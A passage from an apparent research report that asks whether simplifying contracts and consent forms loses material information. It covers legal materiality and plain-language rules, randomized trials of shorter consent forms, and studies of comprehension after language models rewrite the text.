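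Securities law has a better-developed test for omissions, from the US Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National, a company that owned 34% of TSC, wanted to buy the rest of its business. TSC's shareholders had to vote on the deal, and one later sued because the document explaining it left out several facts. The appeals court had defined material facts as "all facts which a reasonable shareholder might consider important". The Supreme Court replaced "might" with "would", requiring a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The shareholder does not have to show that the fact would have changed anyone's vote.

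The Court chose the stricter word partly to keep documents readable. If almost any omission could lead to a lawsuit, managers might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The Court also described a material fact as one that significantly alters the "total mix" of information available to the reader. Among other facts, the document omitted that National's president chaired TSC's board. But it disclosed that he was National's president and a TSC director, and that National had nominated five of TSC's ten directors, so the Court would not call the omission material without a trial. It said, however, that omitting both National's 34% stake and its five nominees would have been misleading as a matter of law.

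Whether a sentence is safe to delete therefore depends on which others remain. A model that assesses each sentence separately might delete both of two overlapping facts because each seems redundant given the other.

Under the FTC's test, a statement or omission is material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product. The FTC presumes that some information is material, including a seller's express claims and, depending on the facts, a product's purpose, safety, effectiveness and cost. Information about warranties, durability and quality is also likely to be material. Sellers need not disclose everything that would benefit consumers, but an omission is misleading when it leaves out qualifying information needed to keep a claim, or a consumer's reasonable expectation, from being misleading. The FTC still used this test in its statement in the Federal Register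 (2016), which added that sellers must disclose such qualifications "prominently and unambiguously".

The securities test is in one respect the broadest of the three. It covers a fact that a reader would seriously consider even if it didn't change their decision, whereas the contract and consumer tests require a likely effect on what the person does. The securities test is the safer guide for rewriting because no one can know in advance which facts will change a particular reader's decision.

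According to legalguide.ie's *Misleading Practices*, European consumer law (Directive 2005/29) also treats hiding material information, or providing it in an unclear or ambiguous way, like leaving it out. A condition stated only in a sentence few customers can follow may therefore count as an omission.

### The duty to write plainly

Article 5 of Directive 93/13 requires written consumer terms to be in "plain, intelligible language". The leading case on this requirement, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Árpád Kásler and Hajnalka Káslerné Rábai v OTP Jelzálogbank Zrt* (2014), supports keeping detail, although a company might read the requirement as a reason to cut it. A Hungarian couple had borrowed 14.4 million forints in May 2008. The bank converted the loan into Swiss francs at its buying rate, about 152.8 forints per franc, and recorded a debt of 94,240.84 francs. The couple had to repay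 it in forints over 25 years, and the bank calculated each installment at its higher selling rate for francs.

Suppose the bank's selling rate was 155 forints per franc on the day of the loan (an invented figure). Repaying 94,240.84 francs would then take about 14.6 million forints, about 207,000 more than the couple had received, even with no interest and no change in exchange rates. A rewrite stating only that the bank converts payments "at its exchange rate" would be easy to read but would hide this cost.

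The court ruled that plain language requires a contract to be both grammatically clear and transparent about its economic consequences. The contract must explain how the conversion works and how the repayment clause relates to the clause on paying out the loan, so that an average consumer can work out those consequences. The court left the Hungarian courts to decide whether this contract did so, taking into account the promotional material and other information the bank provided during negotiations. The quality of a bank's summary might therefore help or hurt its case that the terms were clear.

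Companies have a strong reason to comply with plain-language requirements. Courts may review whether a contract's price or main subject is fair unless those terms are in plain language, and terms they find unfair do not bind the consumer.

New York's duty is narrower. The New York State Senate's *Requirements for use of plain language in consumer transactions* (2020) requires residential leases and most consumer agreements worth up to $250,000 to be clear and coherent, use everyday words, and have suitable sections and headings. A business that breaks this rule owes the consumer any actual damages plus a $50 penalty, but it doesn't owe the penalty if it tried in good faith to comply. The contract remains enforceable despite the violation.

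Moukad concedes that these sums are too small to ensure compliance. She notes that judges found no violation in the first two cases, although they easily could have. The statute regulates how a contract expresses its terms but doesn't require the company to explain their consequences. A loan like the Káslers' might satisfy it with two short clauses, one on the buying rate and one on the selling rate, that no borrower would think to compare.

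Some disclosure rules are much stricter about wording. The federal Truth in Lending Act prescribes what lenders must disclose about consumer credit. It requires them to use the terms "finance charge" and "annual percentage rate" and to make both more conspicuous than almost everything else. If a model changed "annual percentage rate" to "interest rate", the disclosure would break the rule and could mislead the borrower, because the annual percentage rate includes certain fees. In the Káslers' loan, the interest rate was 5.2%, but fees raised the annual rate to 7.43%. New York's statute avoids conflict with such rules by exempting any wording that other laws require.

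Prescribed disclosures have critics too. According to Moukad, consumers found total disclosure more confusing than informative, and lenders complained about lawsuits over minor mistakes.

### What the small words do

Under the invented cancellation clause, a customer who cancels within 14 days of delivery gets a refund for unused goods. Cancelling later costs 20% of the price unless the goods are defective. Nearly every phrase in the clause has a legal effect, as the table shows.

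| Words in the original | Legal effect | Poor rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| "may cancel" | Gives the customer a choice, not a duty | Conveyed |
| "within fourteen (14) days of delivery" | Sets a deadline and the event that starts it | Starting event omitted |
| "shall receive a full refund" | Obliges the seller to pay | Conveyed |
| "provided that the goods remain unused" | Adds a condition | Omitted |
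| "a charge of 20% of the purchase price" | Sets the cost of canceling later | Omitted |
| "save where the goods are defective" | Creates an exception to the charge | Omitted |

On a $500 purchase, the simplified version omits the $100 charge for canceling after the deadline and the right to cancel without that charge if the goods are defective. Omitting the right is probably worse, because nothing prompts the customer to look for it. A customer who expects a refund for used goods will learn that they must be unused when the seller refuses, and can then read the contract. But a customer who finds a defect on day twenty and believes the deadline has passed may never contact the seller.

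A better rewrite could read: "You can cancel within 14 days of delivery. If you have not used the goods, you get all your money back. If you cancel later, you pay 20% of the price, unless the goods are defective." This version replaces "provided that" and "save where" with "if" and "unless" without losing any content.

It also keeps an ambiguity in the original. The original doesn't make clear whether a customer who uses the goods and then wants to cancel on day ten can't cancel at all or can cancel but not get a full refund. A model could easily remove the ambiguity by writing "You can cancel within 14 days if you have not used the goods", which is shorter but may take away a right that a court would have recognized. If the seller is preparing the rewrite, a lawyer should settle the question, but a rewrite that only explains an existing contract should point out the uncertainty.

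Changing "must" to "may" can be just as serious. "The seller may refund you" leaves the refund to the seller's discretion, while "must refund you" gives the customer a right they can enforce. Deadlines are easy to lose because the sentence still makes sense without them. "Your plan renews every year unless you cancel" omits the date by which the customer must cancel. Directive 93/13 lists automatic renewal with an unreasonably early cancellation deadline among the terms that may be unfair, so the date can decide whether the term is valid.

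Defined terms are particularly risky because they often look like ordinary words. A contract may define "Customer" to exclude businesses, so a rewrite addressed to "you" could make a shop owner expect rights they don't have. *Van Hove* (2015), which Osborne Clarke summarizes, concerned insurance that covered loan payments during a borrower's "total incapacity for work". The policy's definition determines whether that includes someone who can no longer do their old job but could do an easier one. If a rewrite changes the phrase to "if you can't work" without including the definition, the borrower has to guess. The EU court applied the *Kásler* test, so the borrower had to be able to work out the economic consequences here as well.

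### Should settled legal terms stay?

Some lawyers object to replacing legal terms at all. Courts have already decided what many of these terms mean, which gives both sides of a contract some certainty. It may take a lawsuit to establish what a new phrase means. Critics of New York's plain-language law feared that contracts would become longer and might become unenforceable once lawyers could no longer rely on established meanings.

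The legal scholar David Mellinkoff, whom Moukad quotes, replied that the meanings courts give to words are less fixed than lawyers suppose, because new circumstances leave them "prodded, stretched, squeezed and reshaped". Moukad adds that judges can interpret plain words by their everyday meanings. Citibank's experience gives this view some support. A vice president reported that by April 1979 the bank had faced no litigation over its new contracts and had lost no money. But this is one bank's own account of only four years, and much of the change consisted of the bank giving up rights, which borrowers had little reason to challenge.

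The objection is stronger for phrases that contain a legal test. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, treating people differently because of age is lawful if it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". In a 2025 example from Zimina-Poirot and colleagues, ChatGPT simplified this to having "a good reason" and acting in a way that was "fair and reasonable". An employer with a good reason for a policy can still fail the proportionality test if a less discriminatory policy would have worked as well. The phrase "fair and reasonable" conveys this requirement only vaguely.

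The charity Citizens Advice also replaced the phrase, with "a good enough reason", but it added the example that a doctor's practice may give free flu shots only to people over 65 because flu is more dangerous for them. The example makes the rule much easier to grasp, but an employer still wouldn't learn from it to look for a less discriminatory option. A version meant to guide a decision could keep the statutory phrase, explain both of its parts and then give the example.

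Most legal phrasing can be replaced with everyday words. "Save where" can become "unless", and "provided that" can also be replaced once the drafter has decided what the condition applies to. The terms worth keeping are those that legislation prescribes, such as "annual percentage rate", those that the contract defines, and those for which courts have developed a test that everyday words don't express. An explanation beside these terms should be accurate enough to stand alone, because many readers will skip the term and rely on the explanation.

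## Do simpler or shorter documents improve understanding?

Rules that require plain language assume that readers understand plainer documents better. Researchers have tested this since at least 1969, mostly with hand-simplified consent forms for medical research. Trials of text simplified by language models are much more recent. The results vary, partly because a simplified form usually has both easier wording and less content than its original. If readers of the simplified form do better on a test, either change could be the reason. Cutting content, however, carries the greater risk of losing something material.

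### One drug study, three consent forms

*A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) compared three consent forms for the same study of a stroke-prevention drug. The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used the longest, a 21-page form, in a real trial across 30 countries. The researchers made a 14-page version by removing repetition, shortening sentences, replacing difficult words, and putting the risks in tables and the clinic visits on timelines. Their three-page version followed the FDA's draft template for key information. The researchers randomly assigned 334 American adults to read one of the forms online and imagine being a patient considering the study. Participants couldn't turn back to earlier pages or consult the form while they answered 14 questions about it.

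Readers of the 14-page form got 79.3% of the answers right, compared with 65.7% for the 21-page original and 69.3% for the three-page form. The 14-page form's lead over both of the others is statistically significant, but the gap between the 21-page and three-page forms could easily be due to chance. Scores differed most on the drug's most common risk, which 68% of readers could name after reading the 14-page form, 57% after the three-page form and only 31% after the original.

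Shortening the form from 21 pages to 14 changed almost everything at once, cutting 44% of the words, lowering the reading grade from 10.7 to 6.0, and adding tables and timelines. Shortening it from 14 pages to three removed another 65% of the words but barely changed the reading grade, so that comparison mostly tests the effect of cutting content. Readers scored ten percentage points lower on the three-page form, or 1.4 questions out of 14.

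Readers of the three-page form may have understood less because it explained less, or because some of the answers were missing from it. The article's main text does not state whether the three-page form answers all 14 questions. A university ethics board had checked that it complied with regulations, but a compliant form can still omit facts that a quiz asks about. Readers of the three-page form did significantly worse than readers of the 14-page form on only three questions, and two or three missing answers would be enough to produce the whole gap. They were also the most likely to ask for more information about the study's procedures (14.5%, against 2.9% of those who read the original).

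The 14-page form may not have helped the people who most needed help. Emanuel and colleagues recruited extra participants from ethnic minorities and extra participants without a high school diploma, and report that the form neither improved nor worsened their comprehension.

### Shorter forms with similar wording

Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017), in *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, ran a far larger test within START, an international trial of when people with HIV should begin treatment. They randomly assigned 154 clinics to use either the standard consent form or a concise one that was almost 70% shorter, and surveyed 4,229 people right after they signed. The main question was how the researchers would decide who started treatment early. Of those given the standard form, 82.0% chose the correct answer, "a random method like flipping a coin", compared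 with 80.2% of those given the concise one.

This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new version is at most slightly worse than the old one. The researchers had set the limit at 7.5 percentage points. After allowing for differences between clinics, they estimated that the concise form's true effect was between 3.7 points worse and 5.2 points better, so even the worst case was within the limit. The median score on all 16 comprehension questions was 13 in both groups.

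*Parental Comprehension of Standard and Simplified Information Consent Forms* (Lord, Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a form describing an invented diabetes drug, read by parents of children in a Montreal hospital. The simplified form was about 45% shorter, but Quebec prescribes the legal clauses in such forms word for word, and the reading level stayed at roughly grade 11 to 12. Of the 150 parents who answered the questions, 135 had read their whole form. Among these, 55.7% of the simplified group met the researchers' threshold for good comprehension, compared with 46.2% of the standard group. That difference could be due to chance, and the average scores were nearly identical, at 17.87 and 17.75 out of 25.

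Matsui, Lie and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms*, came closer to changing length alone. For a real genetic study in Japan, they cut the form by about two-thirds but kept the layout, illustrations and vocabulary level. The people who joined the study remembered about as much with either form. Shortening the form also didn't significantly increase the number of people who read it. About a third of each group said they had read none of it before their appointment.

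Adding a short summary of key facts to a consent form can improve understanding more than shortening the form. Yu, Fischhoff and Krishnamurti (2019), in *Implementing a New Common Rule Requirement for Informed Consent*, gave 495 people with asthma different versions of a form for a drug trial. Cutting it from 6,000 words to 2,000 did not significantly improve scores on the facts that other patients had rated most relevant to the decision (62%, against 59% for the full form). Adding a box with the ten most relevant statements at the top of the short version raised the score to 65%, significantly better than the full form. This supports the Common Rule's requirement to begin with key information. The gain is small, though, especially since guessing on the true-or-false questions would yield 50%.

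The short version came from earlier work by Krishnamurti and Argo (2016), *A Patient-Centered Approach to Informed Consent*. They asked asthma patients which parts of a 17-page form they would need for their decision, and cut the form to those five pages. They tested it on 83 other patients, some of whom watched a video with the same content instead. Readers of the short form found it more engaging and scored slightly higher on comprehension, but with about 25 people per group, the difference in scores was not significant. The title of the university's announcement, *Shorter Patient Consent Forms, Video Formats Improve Comprehension* (Rea, 2016), is stronger than its text, which describes the new forms only as "equally effective".

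### Easier wording

Few trials have changed a document's wording without also shortening it. In the National Communication Association's *Patients Are Signing Consent Forms They Don’t Understand. We Can Do Better* (2014), the communication researcher Erin Donovan describes one that did. Her team revised a standard Texas consent form by clarifying confusing sentences, removing jargon where they could and defining the technical terms they had to keep. For example, they explained that an acute myocardial infarction is "commonly known as a heart attack". The changes did not increase the form's reading level or overall length.

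Donovan's team gave each of 278 patients in doctors' waiting rooms one of the two versions. Of those who read the original, 4% could explain all of its medical and legal terms, compared with 57% of those who read the revision. Part of this gain arose because the revised form included definitions that patients were then asked to give. Still, the gain was largest among patients with low health literacy, and a readability formula would not have shown any of it.

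Even this careful revision changed the meaning slightly. The original authorizes additional procedures that are "advisable" in the doctors' professional judgment, while the revision authorizes those they believe are "needed". A doctor may consider a procedure advisable without thinking the patient needs it, so a patient who signs the revised form agrees to less.

Rewriting may help most in the legal parts of a consent form. Benatar, Mortimer and colleagues (2012), in *A Booklet on Participants’ Rights to Improve Consent for Clinical Research*, examined 21 forms and found that information about participants' rights took up 44% of the words and was harder to read than the description of the study. They replaced this information with a plain booklet less than half as long and tested the booklet on 282 hospital inpatients, two-thirds of whom completed the questionnaire. Patients with the original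 form correctly answered 49% of the questions about their rights, compared with 64% and 61% in the two groups with the booklet.

One of those two groups also received a simplified and much shorter description of the study itself. That group scored 64% for understanding the study, against 60% for the group with the booklet and the original description, a difference that could be chance. The booklet changed both wording and length, so it is unclear which change made it successful. Even with the booklet, only 40% of patients knew who could see their records.

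The best evidence on wording in contracts is from *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022). The study compared contracts with other kinds of English and found that contracts contain unusually many rare words, passive verbs, capitalized passages and center-embedded clauses, which are clauses placed in the middle of other clauses. An invented example of center-embedding is "The Customer shall, if the goods, which must be unused, are returned within 14 days, receive a refund." In experiments with 184 people, readers understood and remembered excerpts with these features less well than excerpts without them. Center-embedding reduced recall the most.

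This is encouraging for simplification, because a writer can remove center-embedding without removing content. The invented sentence would still have its condition and its deadline if it were rewritten as "You get a refund if you return the goods within 14 days. The goods must be unused."

Clear writing doesn't help people who barely read a document, however. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, asked people to reveal intimate information about their sexual behavior after showing them different versions of a privacy notice. Recommended simplification techniques and a warning label both had little effect on what people understood, what rights they expected to have or how much they disclosed. These results probably differ from those of Martínez and colleagues largely because their participants' task was to read short excerpts, whereas people tend to treat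 a privacy notice as an obstacle to get past.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Asking readers whether they understood a document is a poor substitute for testing them. In Emanuel and colleagues' trial, between 93% and 96% of each group felt well informed or very well informed, even though readers of the original form got a third of the answers wrong and mostly could not name the drug's most common risk. In START, 98.9% of participants were satisfied with how they had learned about the trial, but one in five did not know that their treatment would be chosen at random. Matsui and colleagues found no correlation between how well people thought they understood an issue and whether they remembered the facts about it.

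These results make it hard to interpret trials that rely on readers' opinions. *Randomized, Double-Blind Trial on the Impact of Word Count* (2021) gave people with a history of cancer a consent form of either 2,000 or 6,000 words for the same mock trial. (The trial dropped a 4,000-word version after the first phase.) Among participants, 84% of those given the short form and 91% of those given the long one agreed that its information had helped them decide whether to enroll. The difference was not significant, and finding a form helpful doesn't show that a reader understood it correctly.

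In the same trial, 84% of people with the short form signed it or were willing to, compared with 73% of people with the long form. The higher rate is an improvement if the long form merely tired or confused people into refusing, but the short form may have left out something that would have led some of them to refuse. Without a comprehension test, we can't tell which. Other trials don't settle this. In Emanuel and colleagues' trial, readers of the longest form were the most willing to take part, though not significantly so.

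### Why the results differ

The trials changed wording and length by very different amounts.

| Comparison | Length | Reading grade | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emanuel and colleagues, 21 to 14 pages | 7,080 to 3,941 words | 10.7 to 6.0 | 65.7% to 79.3% |
| Emanuel and colleagues, 14 to 3 pages | 3,941 to 1,376 words | 6.0 to 5.3 | 79.3% to 69.3% |
| Benatar and colleagues, rights | 3,450 to 1,423 words | 16 to 11 | 49% to 61–64% |
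| Benatar and colleagues, study description | 4,674 to 1,651 words | 13 to 10 | 60% to 64% (not significant) |
| Grady and colleagues | 5,927 to 1,821 words | 10.3 to 9.2 | No significant change |
| Lord and colleagues | 8,960 to 4,914 words (French version) | 11–12 for both | No significant change |
| Matsui and colleagues | 10,459 to 3,602 characters | Same vocabulary level | No consistent change |

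Scores rose clearly only when the reading level fell by about five grades. Cutting a form by half or more at a similar reading level made little difference, except with Emanuel and colleagues' three-page form, where it lowered scores. This pattern fits an older trial in which readers understood a sixth-grade form significantly better than one at grade 16, according to the review *Protecting Vulnerable Research Subjects in Critical Care Trials*. But easier wording does not always help. *Randomized controlled trial of an easy-to-read informed consent statement* tested such a form in real cancer trials at 44 institutions, and Grady and colleagues count it among the studies that found no significant improvement in understanding.

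Layout and explanation also matter, and several modest changes together may help more than one alone. American Medical News (2013) reports on a trial that combined eighth-grade text, bigger type, graphics, a shorter form and an oral explanation. Parents who received all five scored 75% better on risks and benefits than parents who received only one.

The oral explanation may have been the most valuable of these. Flory and Emanuel (2004), in *Interventions to Improve Research Participants' Understanding in Informed Consent for Research*, reviewed 42 trials. Longer conversations with staff significantly increased understanding in three of five trials, while improved forms did so in six of 15. In another five trials, staff quizzed participants and corrected their mistakes, an approach known as test and feedback. Scores rose in all five, but the participants may just have memorized the answers.

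Conversations with staff can also hide the effect of a form. Everyone in START could discuss the trial with staff before signing, so staff could clarify whatever either form explained badly. Participants in Montreal and in Emanuel and colleagues' trial had no such help. Receiving the form earlier may also improve understanding. At START clinics that always mailed the form before the visit, 86% of participants understood the random assignment, compared with 78% at other START clinics, although the clinics may have differed in other ways.

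Another possible reason is a ceiling effect, where readers already do so well that a better document has little room to improve their scores. This could apply to START, where more than four in five participants answered the main question correctly with either form. Lord and colleagues offer the same explanation for their study, since about half of the parents had finished university. This is less convincing because the parents averaged only about 71% correct. The nearly unchanged reading level seems a more likely cause.

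In several of these trials, participants answered questions without the form in front of them. This tests memory as well as understanding, and probably puts long documents at a disadvantage because they contain more to remember. In practice, a patient can take a consent form home and look something up, and a customer who finds a defect will normally search the contract for the refund clause. For looking things up, a complete document with good headings could work better than a short one that is easy to remember.

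Healthy volunteers are also imperfect stand-ins for patients. They have less reason to read carefully because nothing depends on their answer. But they aren't ill or frightened, and Emanuel and colleagues had told theirs to expect a test.

### What the trials imply about cutting content

These trials are good evidence that longer forms don't inform people better. None found that the longest version produced the best overall comprehension, and START was large enough to show that a much shorter form reduced understanding on its main question only slightly, if at all. A hospital that removes repetition and boilerplate is therefore unlikely to leave its patients less informed.

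The trials are much weaker evidence that any particular fact can be omitted. A comprehension test detects an omission only if one of its questions is about the missing fact. Every question in Yu and colleagues' test was about either a statement kept in the short version or something that neither version mentioned. The test could therefore show whether the cuts made the remaining facts easier to remember, but not whether readers missed the facts that were cut.

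The concise START consent form left out information that could matter to participants. Grady and colleagues print the risk sections of both forms, which have 616 words in the standard form and 211 in the concise one. The concise section omits the warning that someone in the household might notice the HIV medicines and so discover the infection. It also omits the risk of a blood clot where the needle goes in and the instruction that participants tell their doctor about all other medicines they take. The household warning could be decisive for someone who is hiding the infection from a violent partner, yet both groups had the same median score.

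Letting patients choose the content doesn't fully solve this problem. The patients in Krishnamurti and Argo's study dropped the information about alternative treatments, which the Common Rule requires and the courts treat as essential to a decision. The method kept a statement only if at least two-thirds of the patients rated it relevant to their decision. The cirrhosis warning in the invented liver-surgery form would probably fall below that threshold, because most of the patients rating it would not have cirrhosis.

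## Do readers understand model-simplified text better?

People wrote the simplified forms in those trials. The main experiments on model-written text date from 2025 and 2026, and mostly use short passages or summaries of medical research. Newer models have replaced all the ones tested, and they might produce better results.

### The Google trial

In the largest experiment, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite 31 passages on six subjects, including biomedicine, law and finance. Google designed the system to lose as little content as possible, so the experiment tested simplification rather than summarizing, a distinction Ardila and Kakarmath (2025) make in *Making complex text understandable*.

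The 4,563 participants came from a paid survey platform, and the researchers excluded anyone with a background in the subject they would read about. Each participant read several passages on one subject and answered two multiple-choice questions about each passage. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of six groups. Two groups read the original passages, two read the rewrites and two read both. In each pair, one group could look back at the text while answering and the other could not.

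Among participants who could look back at the text, readers of the originals answered 44.3% of questions correctly and readers of the rewrites 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was also about four points among those who couldn't look back, although their scores were up to nine points lower. Each question had five options, so guessing would yield 20%, and even readers of the rewrites got more than half of the answers wrong. Guidroz and colleagues suspect that payment encouraged people to rush, which would have lowered scores in every group.

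The gain was much larger for biomedical passages, at 14.6 points (8.7 to 20.6). The questions that improved most suggest that putting technical terms in plain language helped. The share of correct answers rose by 38 points on a question about what a disease does to the lungs. The correct option mentioned scarring, but the original passage used only the word "fibrosis", while the rewrite explained that fibrosis is scarring. The share rose by 28 points on another question, for which the rewrite had changed "alcohol-induced locomotor stimulation" to "movement caused by alcohol". A good glossary might have produced much of the gain.

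For legal passages, the gain was 3.5 points. Both Google publications call it significant, but the article's text gives no confidence interval, and a rough comparison with the biomedical result casts doubt on the claim. The biomedical interval extends about six points either side of the estimate. The legal part had a similar number of participants (806, against 783) and the same ten questions, so its interval was probably about as wide, from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 9.5.

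The legal passages also weren't typical of the legal documents people sign. Three of the five came from Wikipedia articles on legal concepts, such as the parol evidence rule. The other two were the closing statement of a sample rental contract and part of a California property disclosure. So only four questions in the trial were about a contract or a disclosure, and none was about a consent form.

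The groups that saw both versions were in the situation closest to that of people who would use Simplify, the feature Google launched along with the study. Simplify rewrites a passage that the user has selected on a web page, so the original is still at hand. Guidroz and colleagues show these groups' results only in supplementary charts, without printing the numbers, so the article gives no figure for how much a rewrite helps someone who also has the original.

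### Model-written and human-written summaries

Checking whether simplified text is easier to understand than a difficult original is a fairly weak test. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's summaries of 50 biomedical abstracts with existing plain language summaries written by people. GPT-4 summarized each abstract in six ways, for example with instructions to prioritize simplicity or faithfulness. The readers were 150 online workers without medical training.

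Readers rated the GPT-4 and human-written summaries about equally for simplicity, coherence and faithfulness, but answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human-written ones. Contrary to the comprehension results, readability formulas graded all six GPT-4 versions as easier. Instructions to the model also had little effect, since the version told to prioritize simplicity received the lowest simplicity ratings. The amount readers wrote down from memory did not differ significantly between the two kinds of summary.

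The questions behind this result may have favored readers of the human-written summaries. Another model, Llama 3, wrote three questions about each study, and readers of either summary got the same three. Guo and colleagues don't state which text Llama 3 worked from. If it was the human-written summary, the questions could cover facts that GPT-4 left out of its own summary of the same abstract.

A randomized trial in Split, Croatia, published in October 2026, involved patients instead of online workers. The 133 participants, who had non-metastatic breast cancer, each read two summaries in Croatian, one about exercise during treatment and one about psychological support. Half read summaries by ChatGPT-4o and half read summaries by Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. The researchers found no significant overall difference in how strongly patients intended to follow the advice,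 which was the main outcome, or in comprehension, trust, clarity or confidence in the decision.

Failing to find a difference in a trial this small doesn't show that the summaries are equally good. The researchers therefore added an equivalence test to check whether the true difference was small enough to ignore in either direction. It supported equivalence for intention, comprehension, trust and clarity, but not for confidence. This analysis wasn't part of the original plan, so it is weaker evidence than START's comparison of consent forms, which had a limit set in advance. The results for comprehension, intention and confidence also varied with the topic. Patients were significantly more confident after reading ChatGPT-4o's summary on psychological support than after reading Cochrane's, so an overall average may hide differences between individual documents.

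The Google trial and these two comparisons are consistent, because a model's text can be easier to understand than a research article and still be no better, or even worse, than a careful human writer's. For a hospital whose staff already write good plain-language forms, the comparison with human writers is more relevant.

Readers' ratings suggest that models may cut too much. In a blinded trial in December 2024, *ChatGPT-4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain-Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, 13 assessors found the model's summaries more readable than the human ones. They judged the level of detail satisfactory in about half of their assessments of ChatGPT-4o's summaries and too superficial in most of the others. Their complaints about the human summaries were more evenly divided between too much detail and too little.

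### Summaries tailored to the reader

Unlike a printed form, a chatbot can also adapt its explanation to each reader. *RELAY* (Chan, Han et al., 2026) tested this with 50 American adults who had no medical background. Each person first read Cochrane's expert-written summaries of three reviews. For three other reviews, they then asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions, and it wrote a summary based on the conversation.

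Readers averaged 9.03 on comprehension with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the tailored ones, a significant difference. Of the 50 readers, 27 scored higher with the tailored summaries and 13 scored lower. Most of those 13 dropped by one point, but in some of the larger drops the conversation had moved into speculation or away from the main findings.

Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice could explain part of the gain. Chan and colleagues chose this order because they thought talking to a chatbot might teach skills that would carry over to ordinary reading. They found no steady improvement within either half of the experiment, which makes practice a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. Of the 83 people who completed the first stage, 33 didn't finish the experiment, and those who stayed may have been unusually motivated.

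A bigger problem is that readers discussed the research with the chatbot before seeing its summary, so the conversation may have helped them more than the summary did. That would fit the older consent trials, in which longer conversations with staff improved understanding more reliably than better forms did.

Tailoring also had drawbacks. In a separate comparison, Chan and colleagues had five models write summaries with and without information about the reader, then scored them with a model judge, a language model prompted to assess another text. The source supported 97.6% of the claims GPT-5.2 made when simplifying without information about the reader, and 92.3% when the prompt included a first-person life story of the reader. The judge also checked the explanations GPT-5.2 added against excerpts from medical research, and the share it could verify fell from 64.2% to 48.8%. The unverified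 explanations weren't necessarily false, since the judge had only five excerpts to check against, but a patient couldn't easily tell which were false.

The judge also checked whether the summaries introduced or reinforced biased statements about protected groups. It found no cases in summaries from GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had the highest rate, 6.5%, when the prompt included the reader's life story.

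These safety scores cover only what a summary states, so they can't detect a missing risk. Tailoring a summary to a reader's questions could make such omissions more likely, because the summary may skip whatever the reader didn't know to ask about. For example, a summary based on Maree Whitaker's questions to her eye surgeon could easily have left out the risk to her good eye.

### No trials with people who are about to sign

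No published randomized trial appears to have tested what people understood after reading a model-simplified consent form or contract that they were deciding whether to sign. The closest work is *AI meets informed consent*, which used GPT-4 to summarize consent forms from cancer trials. More than 80% of the participants surveyed said they understood the trial better. But Emanuel and colleagues' trial of human-written forms showed that readers' own impressions are a poor substitute for a test.

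The missing trials matter because paid readers differ from real signatories, who can ask a doctor or a lawyer about anything unclear. Real signatories also face a whole document, whereas Google's participants read single paragraphs. Guidroz and colleagues tried longer texts in a pilot but found that these could turn the exercise into a search for the answer. People often search contracts for answers, so tests on short passages miss a skill that readers need in practice.

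### Lost facts that no question asks about

Even a well-run trial with real signatories could miss a dangerous omission if no question covered the missing fact. For example, a test on the invented liver-surgery passage might cover only how often bile leaks occur and what treatment they may need. Rewrite A gives both facts in plain words, while the original is much harder to read. Readers of Rewrite A would probably score higher, but they wouldn't learn that the operation can be fatal.

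In the Google trial, Gemini distorted a biomedical passage about CAR T-cell therapy, which uses a patient's own immune cells against cancer. The original gives a response rate of 9% for solid tumors. Gemini's rewrite gives "only a 9% success rate overall", which sounds like a figure for every kind of cancer. The therapy works far better against some blood cancers, so a patient with leukemia could wrongly dismiss it. Neither question about the passage concerns the 9%, so the distortion could not lower anyone's score. Biomedicine was also the subject with the largest gain in comprehension.

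The questions about the Californian property disclosure could also have missed an omission. The disclosure warns about a garage door opener, a pool barrier, a water heater that may not be secured, and window bars that may not open quickly. The questions covered only the pool and the window bars. Gemini kept the water heater warning, but the scores would have been the same if it hadn't.

Researchers may miss the loss of a fact even when they ask about it, if they look only at average scores. Suppose a rewrite omits the answer to one of ten questions, and correct answers to that question fall from 48% to the 20% expected from guessing. The average then drops by only 2.8 points, which small gains on the other nine questions could easily offset. Guidroz and colleagues compared individual questions and found that readers did worse on some of them after simplification, but couldn't tell whether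 this was due to chance or to distortions in the rewrites.

The source of the questions also matters, because questions written from a rewrite cannot cover what it omits. Google's researchers wrote theirs from the originals without seeing the rewrites, so their questions could in principle expose a loss. To show that a rewrite kept everything material, a test would need at least one question for each material claim in the original. For a long contract, comparing the two texts directly would be much quicker.

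Simplified text can therefore get good results from readers and still contain errors. The ASCO Post, a cancer news publication, reports on a German trial in which a language model simplified patients' CT scan reports. The simplified reports were easier to read, but the model introduced clinically relevant errors.

### Confidence in an incomplete rewrite

In the Google trial, confidence rose in more subjects than understanding did. Readers rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale, and the rewrites raised the average by 0.24 points. The increase was significant in five of the six subjects, including biology and literature, where Guidroz and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy. They conclude that confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension. Chan and colleagues likewise found no correlation between how highly readers rated the summaries and how well they understood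 them.

In Guo and colleagues' experiment, readers who rated a summary as simpler or more faithful tended to answer slightly more questions correctly. But people who considered themselves experts on a topic did worst. 21% of them got more than two of the three questions right, compared with 53% of those who had never encountered the topic.

Greater confidence is welcome when a reader has understood a complete text, but it is a hazard after an incomplete rewrite because it removes a reason to ask for help. Someone who struggles with the original liver-surgery passage knows they haven't understood it and may ask the surgeon to explain. A patient with cirrhosis who reads Rewrite A finds nothing confusing in it and has no reason to ask whether cirrhosis makes the operation more dangerous, so the surgeon loses a chance to notice the missing warning.

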